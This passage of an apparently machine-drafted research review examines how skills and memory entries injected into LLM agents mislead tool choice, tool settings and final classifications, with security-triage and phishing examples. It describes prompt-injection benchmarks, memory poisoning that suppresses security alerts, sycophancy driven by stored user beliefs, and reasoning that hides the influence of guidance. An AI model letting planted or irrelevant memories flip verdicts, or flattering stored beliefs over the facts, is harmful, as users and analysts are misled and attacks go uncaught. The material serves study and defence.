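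In another 14 regressions, the agent never opened a skill. Claude Code answered a question about customs duties correctly without a skill library, but gave the same wrong answer with all three libraries. Two of the skill descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", which may have steered it towards a different set of figures. A description can therefore change a run even when the skill's body never loads. The effect was more often helpful, since two of the agents made most of their spreadsheet gains without opening a skill.

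Tank and Nama ran each condition only once per task, so chance accounts for some of these changes. If an agent solves a task 80 per cent of the time with or without the skill, it will still solve the task only without the skill in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of paired runs, and only with it in another 16 per cent.

*HexaShell* (2026), a study of agents that write code for robots, gives an idea of the size of this noise. Each comparison repeated the same episodes with one change to the agent:

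| Change | Episodes | Gains | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills added | 1,020 | 234 | 37 |
| Remembered findings added | 1,260 | 99 | 91 |
| Robot measures again after carrying an object | 1,140 | 106 | 108 |

The extra measurement changed the outcome in 214 episodes but had no net effect. The remembered findings produced much the same pattern. Skills, by contrast, produced far more gains than regressions.

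Repeated runs give firmer evidence of harm. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), a model rewrote skills 30 times without feedback on whether the changes helped. An agent then attempted each task 16 times with the original skill and 16 times with the final version. It solved 14 tasks at least once with the original but never with the final version, while the reverse was true of only 2 tasks.

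### Limits of labels from a model judge

The 65.7 per cent figure for procedural anchoring describes how skills appeared to work, but it is weak evidence of how often they changed the result. The judge credited the skill with success in 61.6 per cent of skill runs, almost all of the runs that succeeded. Yet agents with no guidance solved 59.1 per cent of the same sets, so many of the successes credited to a skill would probably have happened without it.

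The judge also labelled 10.4 per cent of the runs without guidance as successes guided by a skill, although those agents had received none. Its instructions may have encouraged such errors. It was given each run's outcome before explaining it, and only the first 4,000 and last 8,000 characters of each trajectory, which leaves out most of the steps in a long run.

Jiang and colleagues had a person check part of the process. The checker confirmed that the descriptions behind the taxonomy matched the runs, then sorted 238 of them into the twelve modes and agreed with the model on 95.8 per cent. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is very common, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

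κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), two graders agree on 90 per cent of cases but would agree on 82 per cent by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. The human check reached 0.952, which is very high, but it tested the sorting of short descriptions and did not cover the later labels that produced the 65.7 per cent.

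The regression labels in *The Regression Tax* have a similar weakness, since a single author assigned them all. Experiments that change the guidance can provide stronger evidence. Tank and Nama recommend running each task with no skills, with descriptions only, and with full skills, which would separate the effect of a skill's description from that of its full instructions. Researchers with access to a model's internal scores can also use the wrong-tool margin to measure its preference between tools just before it acts, instead of inferring the skill's influence from a transcript.

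## How injected guidance leads to wrong tool calls

Guidance written in good faith can misdirect a tool call in two ways. A skill can lead the agent to pick a tool that suited an earlier task but does not suit this one. A stored note about the user's habits can change a tool's settings, such as how thoroughly it checks a file, without changing which tool the agent picks. Either error can do more harm than a mistake in written text, because the software carries out the call immediately.

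### Imitating a procedure that does not fit

Skills mostly help through procedural anchoring, which means giving the agent a ready-made order of steps, but an agent that follows those steps can miss a difference between the old task and the new one. *G-Skill* (2026) gives an example from a simulated online shop. The shopper asked for a product in blue, but the agent's context held a step, marked as helpful, from a similar purchase where an agent had clicked "wine". Both colours were on the page, and the agent chose wine. In a household simulation, the same model went back to a countertop it had already found empty because it confused an apple in the retrieved record with one it had seen itself.

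Similarity retrieval encourages such errors, since it selects skills that resemble the task. A skill written only from successful runs also contains nothing about the cases where its procedure fails. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, call the result the Skill Imitation Trap and measure it inside the model. (*MUSE-Autoskill*, discussed above, also has a first author named Lin.)

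Their measure is the wrong-tool margin:

*m* = max { ℓ(*y*) : *y* in *W* } − max { ℓ(*y*) : *y* in *C* }

ℓ(*y*) is the model's raw score, or logit, for producing token *y* next. *W* contains the first tokens of the names of similar but wrong tools. *C* contains the first token of the correct tool's name and the tokens that would begin a reply without a tool call. The researchers take the scores just before the model starts to write the tool's name, so no later correction can hide the preference.

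In an invented example, the security agent should search the logs, but its context holds a skill from past maintenance alerts that ends by closing the alert. The model gives these scores:

| Next step | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | Wrong | 14 |
| Mute the host | Wrong | 11 |
| Search the logs | Correct | 12 |
| Call no tool | Abstain | 9 |

The margin is 14 − 12 = 2 logits, which makes the wrong option e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the correct one. If a warning in the skill cuts the score for closing the alert to 10, muting the host becomes the best wrong option, and the margin falls to 11 − 12 = −1, making the correct tool the most likely choice.

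### Margins with and without stated limits

Lin and colleagues collected decision points where retrieval returned a skill that resembled the task but did not apply. They compared ordinary skills, which contained a goal, a procedure and a list of tools, with skills that also stated their limits. Two more versions replaced the limits with other text of the same length.

| Guidance in the context | Wrong-tool margin |
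|---|---|
| No skill | 7.31 |
| Two skills drawn from successes | 10.71 |
| The same, with irrelevant padding | 6.60 |
| The same, with extra procedural text | 5.14 |
| Two skills with stated limits | 2.26 |

Even with no skill, the model strongly favoured a wrong tool over the best alternative, which shows how hard these cases were. Ordinary skills increased this margin by 3.40, or 47 per cent, which multiplies the odds of the wrong tool against the best alternative by about 30.

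Stating the limits lowered the margin by 8.45 compared with ordinary skills. But irrelevant padding alone lowered it by 4.11 and extra procedural text by 5.57, perhaps because any added text weakens the influence of the original procedure. The content of the limits therefore accounts for 2.88 to 4.34 of the improvement, or about a third to a half.

A margin of 2.26 is still positive. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its highest-scoring option, so a lower margin changes the call only when it falls below zero. This evidently happened in some cases, because skills with limits also reduced the rate of wrong calls, most clearly at the retrieval depths where ordinary skills did worst.

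### What the attention tests establish

To check whether the model was using the limits, Lin and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of the current one. They divided the average weight per token on the limits by the average weight per token on the procedure. When the model was choosing a tool, this ratio was 0.15 if the skill applied, 1.23 if it did not, and 1.81 after a step had failed, so the model attended to the limits mainly when they were relevant. The padded versions did not show the same pattern.

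Attention weights can be high without affecting the output, so the researchers also ran a knockout test. They left the prompt unchanged but blocked the token at which the model chooses its tool from attending to the limits. On Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba, the wrong-tool margin rose by 3.45. Blocking attention to the procedure, or to a random stretch of the same length, had no such effect.

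This shows that reading the limits directly when choosing a tool helps suppress the wrong tool in this model. The limits may also have an indirect effect, because tokens between the skill and the tool call may have picked up information from them. Adding 3.45 to 2.26 gives 5.71, which lies between the margins of the two padded versions, roughly as expected if the limits acted as padding once blocked.

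The same knockout raised the margin by only 0.27 on Qwen3-14B, about a thirteenth as much as on the smaller model. Blocking the limits multiplied the odds of the wrong tool by about 31 on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger one. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the information over more internal pathways, but they did not test this, and the larger model may depend less on the limits. They ran no knockout on their two largest models.

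The paper's introduction states that blocking attention to the limits "recovers 69.4% of the imitation-trap effect". This percentage is a share of the difference in wrong-tool margin, measured in logits, between ordinary skills and skills with limits. It does not mean that the limits prevent 69.4% of wrong calls. The printed margins give 41% instead (3.45 out of a gap of 8.45), and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

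### Results on whole tasks

The full method, Boundary-Aware Skill Memory (BASM), gives each skill four extra fields: when it applies, signs of risk, actions to avoid, and ways to recover. A model writes the skills from logged runs, using failed runs as evidence for the warnings. The software adds a skill's limits to the context only when they seem relevant to the current state. It also checks each proposed call against these limits and can block or revise it. When a step fails, a repair loop adds a hint to the next step.

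Lin and colleagues compared BASM with three alternatives: no memory, ordinary skills, and ordinary skills that also stated when they apply. BFCL tests function calls over several turns, and AppWorld tests longer tasks in simulated apps. AgentDojo plants prompt injections in the data that an agent's tools return. It measures how much real work the agent completes and how often the attack succeeds. All figures are percentages.

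| Test and model | No memory | Ordinary skills | With conditions for use | BASM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen3-8B | 34.13 | 33.88 | 35.25 | 38.88 |
| BFCL, Qwen3-14B | 39.88 | 37.38 | 41.00 | 42.50 |
| BFCL, Qwen3-32B | 43.50 | 46.75 | 46.38 | 46.88 |
| BFCL, Qwen3.5-397B | 52.00 | 53.38 | 51.63 | 53.75 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3-8B | 29.76 | 33.33 | 33.33 | 36.31 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3-14B | 33.33 | 46.43 | 53.57 | 57.14 |
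| AppWorld, Qwen3-32B | 62.50 | 66.07 | 60.12 | 76.19 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-397B | 35.12 | 52.98 | 52.98 | 54.76 |
| AgentDojo work completed, Qwen3-8B | 40.99 | 31.51 | 31.61 | 35.93 |
| AgentDojo work completed, Qwen3-14B | 29.93 | 31.40 | 31.61 | 33.51 |
| AgentDojo attacks succeeding, Qwen3-8B | 8.01 | 10.01 | 10.54 | 5.90 |
| AgentDojo attacks succeeding, Qwen3-14B | 3.79 | 6.01 | 6.11 | 2.95 |

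Ordinary skills made the two smaller models perform worse on BFCL than they did without memory, as expected from the margins. The skills also made both models more vulnerable to injected instructions on AgentDojo.

BASM has the best overall score in every row but one, though some of its leads are tiny. On BFCL, it beats ordinary skills by one task in 800 with Qwen3-32B and by three with the 397-billion-parameter model. On AppWorld, it leads the next-best method by 17 tasks out of 168 with Qwen3-32B but by only three with the largest model. The abstract's improvement of "up to 23.8%" on AppWorld is BASM's lead over no memory with Qwen3-14B, measured in percentage points. The largest gain over ordinary skills is 10.7 points, with the same model.

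The exception is task completion on AgentDojo with Qwen3-8B, where the agent did best with no memory. BASM also loses on parts of BFCL. The most direct test of the imitation problem is a BFCL subset that withholds a function the agent needs, so the agent has to resist calling a similar one. The largest model scored 51.5 per cent on that subset with BASM and 53.0 per cent with ordinary skills. In a task-by-task comparison with skills padded to the same length, the two won about equally often on BFCL, and BASM came out slightly ahead on AppWorld.

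The stated limits do not explain all of the gains either. With the limits in the prompt but no repair loop, Qwen3-8B scored 38.38 per cent on BFCL, close to the full method's score. On AppWorld it scored 29.17 per cent, solving one task fewer than with no memory, and attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 10.54 per cent of the time. The text examined in the attention tests can account for the gain on BFCL, but the gains on AppWorld and AgentDojo also needed the repair loop.

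### Evidence from newer models

Lin and colleagues tested four models with extended reasoning switched off, and all four are now well behind the best available. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Most of its tasks were ones the skills were meant for, but 53 shared a topic with a skill without needing its procedure. Across six models, those that were best at following relevant skills tended to be worse at ignoring irrelevant ones, though six models are too few to establish a general rule. The errors had a familiar cause, as agents mostly opened an unnecessary skill when the request looked like a document in the skill's subject area.

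Opening the wrong skill often does no harm to the answer. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (Guo, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 199 questions in mathematics, logic and medical calculation, each with a similar but incorrect skill. Twelve answers went from right to wrong, and six of those errors persisted when the researchers reran the questions. Another six answers went from wrong to right. In 169 cases, the skill only added overhead and did not change whether the answer was correct. The questions involved no tool calls, so the model could not take an irreversible action.

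Guo and colleagues also tested whether written limits are the best way to decide when to load a skill. They ran 12 tasks per skill, each with and without it, and then loaded the skill only for new tasks resembling those where it had helped. This method succeeded on 91.3 per cent of 160 new tasks. When a model instead turned the same runs into written limits and another check applied them, the success rate was 85.6 per cent. This is only a rough test of written limits, because that version could use at most 256 words and lacked most of BASM's other parts.

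A newer method, described in *Learning When Skills Work* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), uses a skill's revision history to find when its guidance applies. It identifies the revision that introduced a behaviour and compares the tasks that revision fixed with those it broke. A model infers a condition that separates the two groups, and the method adds the behaviour to the final skill with that condition attached. On four recent models, including GPT-6-Luna and Qwen3.8-Max, this beat the best competing method by 2.7 to 5.8 points on average over five benchmarks. It came first or joint first on AppWorld with every model, but not on every benchmark.

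### Personal habits that change tool settings

A note in memory can affect a tool call even if it doesn't describe a procedure. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues studied notes about users' private lives in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026). In one scenario, the note says that the user likes to skim novels, and the user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The agent calls the right tool but sets its validation mode to "quick" when the job calls for "comprehensive".

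Their benchmark, MemDrift, has 105 such scenarios. They cover seven professional fields, from healthcare to marketing, and five traits: impatience, frugality, minimalism, comfort with risk, and self-reliance. Each scenario has one tool and a list of settings that matter for performance, safety, security or legal compliance. The agent runs five times with no personal memories, five times with neutral ones, and five times with five or six memories that reflect the trait. Fixed rules then count the settings that moved to a worse value than in the run without memories:

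*r* = (settings that got worse) / (settings that matter)

Drift is the rate at which trait memories worsen a tool's important settings, minus the rate for neutral memories. If a tool has four important settings, and trait memories worsen two while neutral memories worsen none, the drift is 50 percentage points. Subtracting the neutral rate removes changes that any memory, or chance, would cause.

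| Model | Neutral memories | Trait memories | Drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 83.0% | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5% | 79.7% | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.9% | 72.3% | 64.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.0% | 70.0% | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.1% | 66.0% | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 50.0% | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 40.7% | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.2% | 38.3% | 33.1 |

These rates describe a worst case and do not measure how often drift happens to ordinary users. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and revised each one over four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the most effective version. The results still show that the weakness is general, since six of the seven other models drifted more than GPT-5.2.

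The models could have asked the user which setting to choose, but they seldom did. In a separate test that let them reply in words, seven models asked for clarification in 1 to 32 per cent of runs, and only one asked in more than 11 per cent.

Drift also occurred when memory software chose what to store and retrieve. With Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem, GPT-5.4 worsened 35 to 41 per cent of the important settings and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 to 73 per cent. Dabas and colleagues report that these systems often remove the personal context from a note, so a remark about meals becomes a general preference for speed. The study's simulated users contributed to this. In a published example, the user ends by asking the assistant for short answers to casual questions, which is already a request about the agent's behaviour.

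### Words and traits

Some of the drift comes from shared words. A traveller's taste for "economy" seats can push the model towards an "economy" setting in an unrelated tool. To measure this, Dabas and colleagues gave each scenario the memories written for another scenario with the same trait, and checked that these memories contained no terms from the request and none of the tool's possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85 per cent of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41 per cent, so shared words caused a small part of the drift in Gemini and more than half of it in GPT-5.4.

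The rest seems to come from the trait itself. The researchers wrote out each tool call up to an important setting and recorded Llama 3.3 70B's internal activations just before it chose the value, once with instructions to act on the trait and once with instructions to do the opposite. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that corresponds to the trait. Memories about private life moved the activations in the same direction, although they contained no instructions about tools.

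The researchers then pushed the activations the opposite way in 66 calls that had drifted, which restored the correct value in 49 of them (74 per cent). This is good evidence of causation in that model, but they did not repeat the experiment on any other. Replacing the matching words in the memories with synonyms also had a partial effect, reducing drift from 33.1 to 23.7 points.

Many real tools have settings of this kind. Dabas and colleagues used a model to scan 6,062 tools on 288 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The model flagged 608 of them, or 10 per cent, as susceptible. The researchers then copied the definitions of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools into a test system, with no live systems involved, and caused drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one test, the agent made a code project public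 instead of private, exposing code covered by US health-privacy law.

### Attempts to prevent drift

Telling GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore irrelevant ones lowered its rate of worsened settings from 50 to 33 per cent, which is still far above the 7 per cent with neutral memories.

Removing irrelevant memories before the model reads them works better on the benchmark. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests chat assistants for excessive personalisation, found that memory systems return entries even when none are relevant. It introduced a filter in which a small model checks each entry first. The filter removed every trait memory in MemDrift, but those memories are unrelated to the task by design. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61.0 per cent of the useful memories and let through 10.3 per cent of the irrelevant ones. One useful memory was that the user follows the ethics of the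 philosopher Peter Singer, which matters for meal planning because it implies a vegetarian diet.

In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested MemGate, a small neural network that filters memories without an extra call to a language model. It adjusts each memory's embedding to the current request and then ranks the memories again. They reran the MemDrift scenarios with four memory systems and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 77.1 to 91.4 per cent of scenarios with ordinary retrieval and in 25.7 to 28.6 per cent with MemGate, against 22.9 per cent with no memory. GPT-4o-mini improved much less when it used OpenClaw's memory. Its failure rate fell from 62.9 to 54.3 per cent, against 48.6 per cent with no memory. The high failure rates without memory suggest that the judge also counted errors unrelated to drift. *Beyond Similarity* shares an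 author with the MemDrift paper, so it is not a fully independent check.

### How the two errors differ

The security agent could make either error on the alert from host X. A skill from past maintenance alerts might lead it to close the alert without searching the logs. A note that the user hates waiting might instead lead it to search only the last ten minutes of logs and miss a login from an hour earlier. In the second case, the trajectory has the expected tool in the expected place. The wrong-tool margin would not reveal the error either, because it covers only the choice of tool, not its settings.

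The skill misleads the agent because its procedure was right for a similar task. The note is unrelated to security alerts, but it affects the tool call because a word or trait in it matches one of the tool's settings.

Stated limits also work differently for skills and memories. A skill's author can list the situations where its procedure fails, using failed runs as examples. The memories in MemDrift already described private situations such as meals and holidays, but the models still applied them to professional work. None of these experiments tested memories with an explicit rule against such use. A relevance filter is better suited to memories than to skills. It can discard a memory about meals when the task is a security alert, but it is likely to keep the maintenance skill, which is also about security alerts.

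## How injected guidance changes a final classification

A skipped search or a hastily chosen tool setting does not always change an agent's answer. An agent that searches only the last ten minutes of logs can still label an alert "malicious" if the suspicious login happened in those ten minutes. Guidance can change the label even when every tool call was right, because the agent still has to interpret the evidence.

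### Four routes to a different label

Suppose the login from outside the company in the earlier alert about a new administrator account on host X was part of a real attack. A memory entry or skill could change the label from "malicious" to "benign" in four ways.

The agent may gather less evidence, as it did when the maintenance note led it to skip the log search. Triage agents are prone to this kind of error even without memory. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, 225 of them caused by an attack. All five ran GPT-4.1 and could search the surrounding logs, but each dismissed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. One design, ReAct, uses each tool result to choose its next step. It dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned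 nothing, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned a record. Attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise, so the empty searches may not explain the whole gap.

The agent may instead find the login and interpret it differently, for instance as a contractor logging in from home. In the same study, a design called Self-Refine reviewed its own decisions and reversed 95 of them. In 74 of those cases it had retrieved no new record, so it was reinterpreting what was already in its context. Of the 95 reversals, 16 corrected an error and 79 introduced one.

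A skill can also change the definition of a label, or the threshold for applying it. If a skill defines an alert as malicious only when data has left the company, the new account counts as benign, even though the agent has every fact right. In the triage system described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a "benign" verdict closes the alert if the model's confidence is at least 0.7. A stricter configuration requires 0.9, so a verdict with a confidence of 0.8 would leave the alert open. Definitions can also become too broad. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that writes its own rules after observing real attacks. Attackers could lead it to adopt a rule that still stopped the original attacks but caused a lasting loss of service.

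Finally, the agent can copy a precedent. If the memory holds five past alerts from host X, all labelled benign, the agent may give the sixth the same label without examining it. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that works this way by design. It compares new content with a library of labelled cases, and each sufficiently similar case counts as one vote. No language model classifies the content after retrieval. Operators change the policy by editing the stored labels, so a wrong label directly affects later decisions.

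One entry can affect the classification in several ways at once. The maintenance note may make the agent less likely to search the logs and more lenient in judging whatever it does find.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of cases whose final label changes when a piece of guidance is added and the case stays the same:

*F* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*y*ᵢ(*g*) ≠ *y*ᵢ(∅)]

*N* is the number of cases, *y*ᵢ(*g*) is the label of case *i* with the guidance, and *y*ᵢ(∅) is its label without it. The term **1**[…] equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.

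Flips in each direction need separate counts, as do gains and regressions. Some flips happen by chance. An agent that labels an alert malicious in 90 per cent of identical runs will give different labels in 18 per cent of pairs of runs, so running the cases twice without guidance gives a useful baseline.

Changes in accuracy give only a lower bound on the flip rate. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions with and without a memory that pointed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1 to 40.2 per cent, a drop of 15.9 points. The share of answers that followed the misleading memory rose from 24.3 to 52.3 per cent, so at least 28 per cent of answers changed. Many of these changes did not affect accuracy because the model went from one wrong answer to another.

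### A replay test

A flip does not show which route the guidance took. A replay test can separate the effect of missing evidence from the rest. The tester first runs the agent without the memory entry and records its tool outputs. The tester then adds the entry but gives the agent the recorded outputs, so the evidence cannot change. In a third run, the agent has the entry and gathers its own evidence. Repeating each run many times gives the probability of each label. These figures are invented:

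| Memory entry | Evidence | Probability of "malicious" |
|---|---|---|
| No | Gathered by the agent | 0.90 |
| Yes | Recorded outputs from the run without the entry | 0.60 |
| Yes | Gathered by the agent | 0.20 |

The total fall is 0.70. Of this, 0.30 (0.90 − 0.60) is direct, because the entry changed the label while the evidence stayed the same. The other 0.40 (0.60 − 0.20) comes from changes in the evidence the agent gathered.

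The recorded material must not include the agent's earlier reasoning, which would reveal its first conclusion. The test also needs enough runs. With 100 runs per row, an estimated probability of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.05.

The split can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the tester removes the entry but supplies the thinner evidence from the last row, and the agent answers "malicious" with probability 0.70. The missing evidence alone then lowers the probability by 0.20, and the entry lowers it by the remaining 0.50. The entry has more influence when the evidence is thinner because less of it contradicts the entry.

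The direct effect still combines three routes, which further variations can help separate. Asking the agent for a probability as well as a label can reveal a moved threshold, because the label changes while the probability does not. Removing the verdicts from stored cases but keeping their descriptions tests whether the agent was copying precedents. Giving the agent a fixed written definition tests whether the guidance had replaced the definition it would otherwise use.

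In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code to review, without memory or tools, and changed only the surrounding information, such as whether an earlier analysis had found the code safe or vulnerable. Average susceptibility to the earlier verdict, based on the gap between the "safe" and "vulnerable" versions, was 23.5 per cent. Detections and false alarms rose and fell together by nearly equal amounts. The models' willingness to flag code changed, but they became no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, which is what a moved threshold would produce.

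*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on frontier models, although its 100 samples may have been too few to detect a small effect.

### Higher accuracy with fewer attacks caught

Most security alerts are harmless, so a memory can make an agent miss more attacks and still improve its overall accuracy. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 90 per cent of the attacks and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of the harmless alerts. Host X produces a tenth of all alerts, with the same share of them malicious as on other hosts. A memory entry then leads the agent to label every alert from host X benign.

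| | Without the entry | With the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught (recall) | 90 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Attacks caught on host X | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False alarms | 198 | 178 |
| Alerts sent to analysts | 288 | 259 |
| Share of those that are attacks (precision) | 31% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 98.0% |

The agent loses nine correct detections but avoids about 20 false alarms, so accuracy rises. Precision stays the same, and analysts have less work. Only 29 of the 10,000 classifications flip (0.3 per cent), but they include every attack the agent would have caught on host X. Only recall by host shows this loss. An agent that labelled all 10,000 alerts benign would have even higher accuracy, at 99 per cent.

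Real systems can be misleading in the same way. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, the design that sent the fewest alerts to analysts (8.5 per cent) missed 54.2 per cent of the attack alerts. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) trained an alert classifier on poisoned data. The classifier appeared much better than the original model but failed completely on the attacker's chosen target. The experiment did not test memory.

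### Phishing verdicts with corrupted memories

The closest direct measurement comes from phishing detection. Chen, Kafai and colleagues (2026), in *MemoPhishAgent*, built an agent that checks about 60,000 high-risk web addresses a week in production. It can read a page, inspect screenshots and images, follow links and search the web. Its memory stores the tool calls and verdict from each past case, and the number of close matches determines how it uses them:

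- With no close match, the agent investigates from scratch.
- With some matches, the model sees the old cases as examples and calls only the tools it needs for additional evidence.
- With a full set of matches, the software returns the majority verdict of the old cases.

Memory can therefore lead the agent to gather less evidence or give it the verdict directly. On the researchers' own dataset of web addresses from social media, the agent caught 91.4 per cent of phishing pages with memory and 63.7 per cent without it.

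Chen and colleagues then filled the memory with 100 checked cases, reversed some of the stored verdicts at random, and tested the agent on 500 other addresses.

| Stored verdicts reversed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| 25% | 94.1% | 90.3% | 84.3% |
| 50% | 90.1% | 88.2% | 74.9% |

Accuracy fell by 6.5 points, but the share of phishing pages the agent missed almost tripled, from 8.6 to 25.1 per cent. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the scores in the top row may not come from the same test as those in the other rows. They are identical to the scores from the full dataset of 2,765 addresses.

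Memory can directly force a wrong verdict in the system Chen and colleagues describe, because when the software finds a full set of matches, it returns the stored majority verdict without further investigation. They conclude the opposite, but their experiment probably rarely triggered this rule. With half the stored verdicts wrong at random, a majority vote would be no better than a coin toss, yet the agent still caught three-quarters of the phishing pages with few false alarms. A memory of only 100 cases would seldom supply a full set of matches, but a larger one would do so more often. Random errors also partly cancel out in a vote, whereas planted entries that agree about one site would not.

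No comparable measurement seems to exist for alert triage. The agents in the study by Tsegai and colleagues had no memory. *MemSentry* (2026) includes a scenario in which an unverified sender tries to plant a memory by email that suppresses security alerts, but it tests whether the attempt is detected and doesn't report the effect on triage verdicts. Direct measurements also appear to be missing for content moderation with false precedents and for medical diagnosis with planted memories.

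### Medical and multiple-choice answers

Medical experiments show that honest guidance can improve final answers. SkeMex, the medical agent that stores its experience as skills, averaged 56.08 per cent on seven benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3.2, against 48.20 per cent for the same kind of agent without memory. With Qwen3.6-Plus, the average rose from 48.63 to 59.22 per cent, even though DeepSeek-V3.2 had written the skills.

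Two of the seven benchmarks use a model to grade open answers against a list of criteria, so a higher score on them doesn't necessarily mean the diagnosis changed. On the other five, where each question has a single right answer, the average gain with DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 7.5 points. More than half of that gain came from one set of questions on which every rival memory method also gained at least 10 points, which suggests that almost any stored experience helped there.

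The quality of the stored experience mattered elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues stopped SkeMex from writing new skills, its average on five benchmarks fell from 53.22 to 45.34 per cent. When they let it write skills but removed the estimates of each skill's usefulness, the average fell to 47.16 per cent. CRITIC, a rival method that reuses critiques of past answers, had a slightly higher overall average than using no memory, but its accuracy on difficult medical questions with images fell from 46.62 to 41.22 per cent. These averages show the net effect of guidance but not how many correct answers became wrong.

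*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found skills much less useful. It tested two models in two agent systems, each with a library of mathematical skills and a library of general ones. The tasks were competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Adding skills raised average accuracy in only 2 of 16 comparisons. The model Kimi-K2.6, running in the agent system ZeroClaw, opened the mathematics skill on every attempt at GPQA-Diamond, and its accuracy fell.

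Part of this result is unsurprising because the general library covered subjects such as documents, design and web development, which have little to do with science questions. The model also read the mathematics skill because ZeroClaw's instructions required it, not because it judged the skill relevant. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the library and the loading instructions.

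Zhou and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B memories from one year's mathematics competition and tested it on the next year's. The memories improved its results in one agent system, which put past solutions directly into the prompt, and worsened them in two others, which retrieved summaries. The systems differ in other ways too, so the format may not explain the difference. In all three, the model scored below the 89.2 per cent it reached without agent software.

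### Stored beliefs and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Memory can cause it even when the current request contains no opinion, because the user's earlier beliefs are already in the context. If an analyst once told the triage agent that host X is harmless, that statement could influence how the agent classifies an alert about the host months later.

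*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions that called for a neutral answer, with the user's stored beliefs in the system prompt. The median failure rate was 97.8 per cent, and the lowest was 59 per cent, for GPT-5.2.

These figures are far higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted one bad answer as a failure. A model that gives a bad answer 60 per cent of the time has a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.4³) of failing at least once in three independent attempts. The memories did have an effect, since removing them substantially reduced the failures. The tests covered only chat, so the models had no tools for checking a belief.

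A model can still answer wrongly after retrieving the right evidence if it also retrieves a conflicting memory. Xiang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with the memory system Mem0 on questions where a user's memory conflicted with the facts. The model was right 70.0 per cent of the time when Mem0 retrieved only the evidence, 36.4 per cent when it retrieved both, and 6.5 per cent when it retrieved only the memory. The 70 per cent figure is rough, because Mem0 retrieved only the evidence in just 3 per cent of cases and the three groups contained different questions. The low score with both is more reliable, and the model's score was similarly low, at 25.9 per cent, with another memory system, A-Mem, which retrieved both every time.

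Instructions to be careful had mixed effects. With the whole conversation history in the context, a warning to use memory only when appropriate improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on these conflicts by 31.6 points. The same warning lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks that needed the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" reduced average accuracy by 9.9 to 27.7 points, depending on the memory system.

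Stricter retrieval involves a similar trade-off. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the minimum similarity for retrieving a memory from 0 to 0.6, sycophantic failures fell from 88 to 14 per cent. But failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent, because the filter also removed most of the useful memories.

An agent can also create the misleading memory itself. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,600 tasks for this problem, in which an agent accepts a user's claim, writes it down, and relies on it in a later chat, where it no longer has access to the original conversation.

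### Whether the written reasoning reveals the influence

If injected guidance leads the agent to skip a search, the omission is visible in the trajectory. The other ways guidance can change the classification are harder to detect, because the agent could write that the login "fits contractor access" without mentioning the maintenance note that made this interpretation seem likely.

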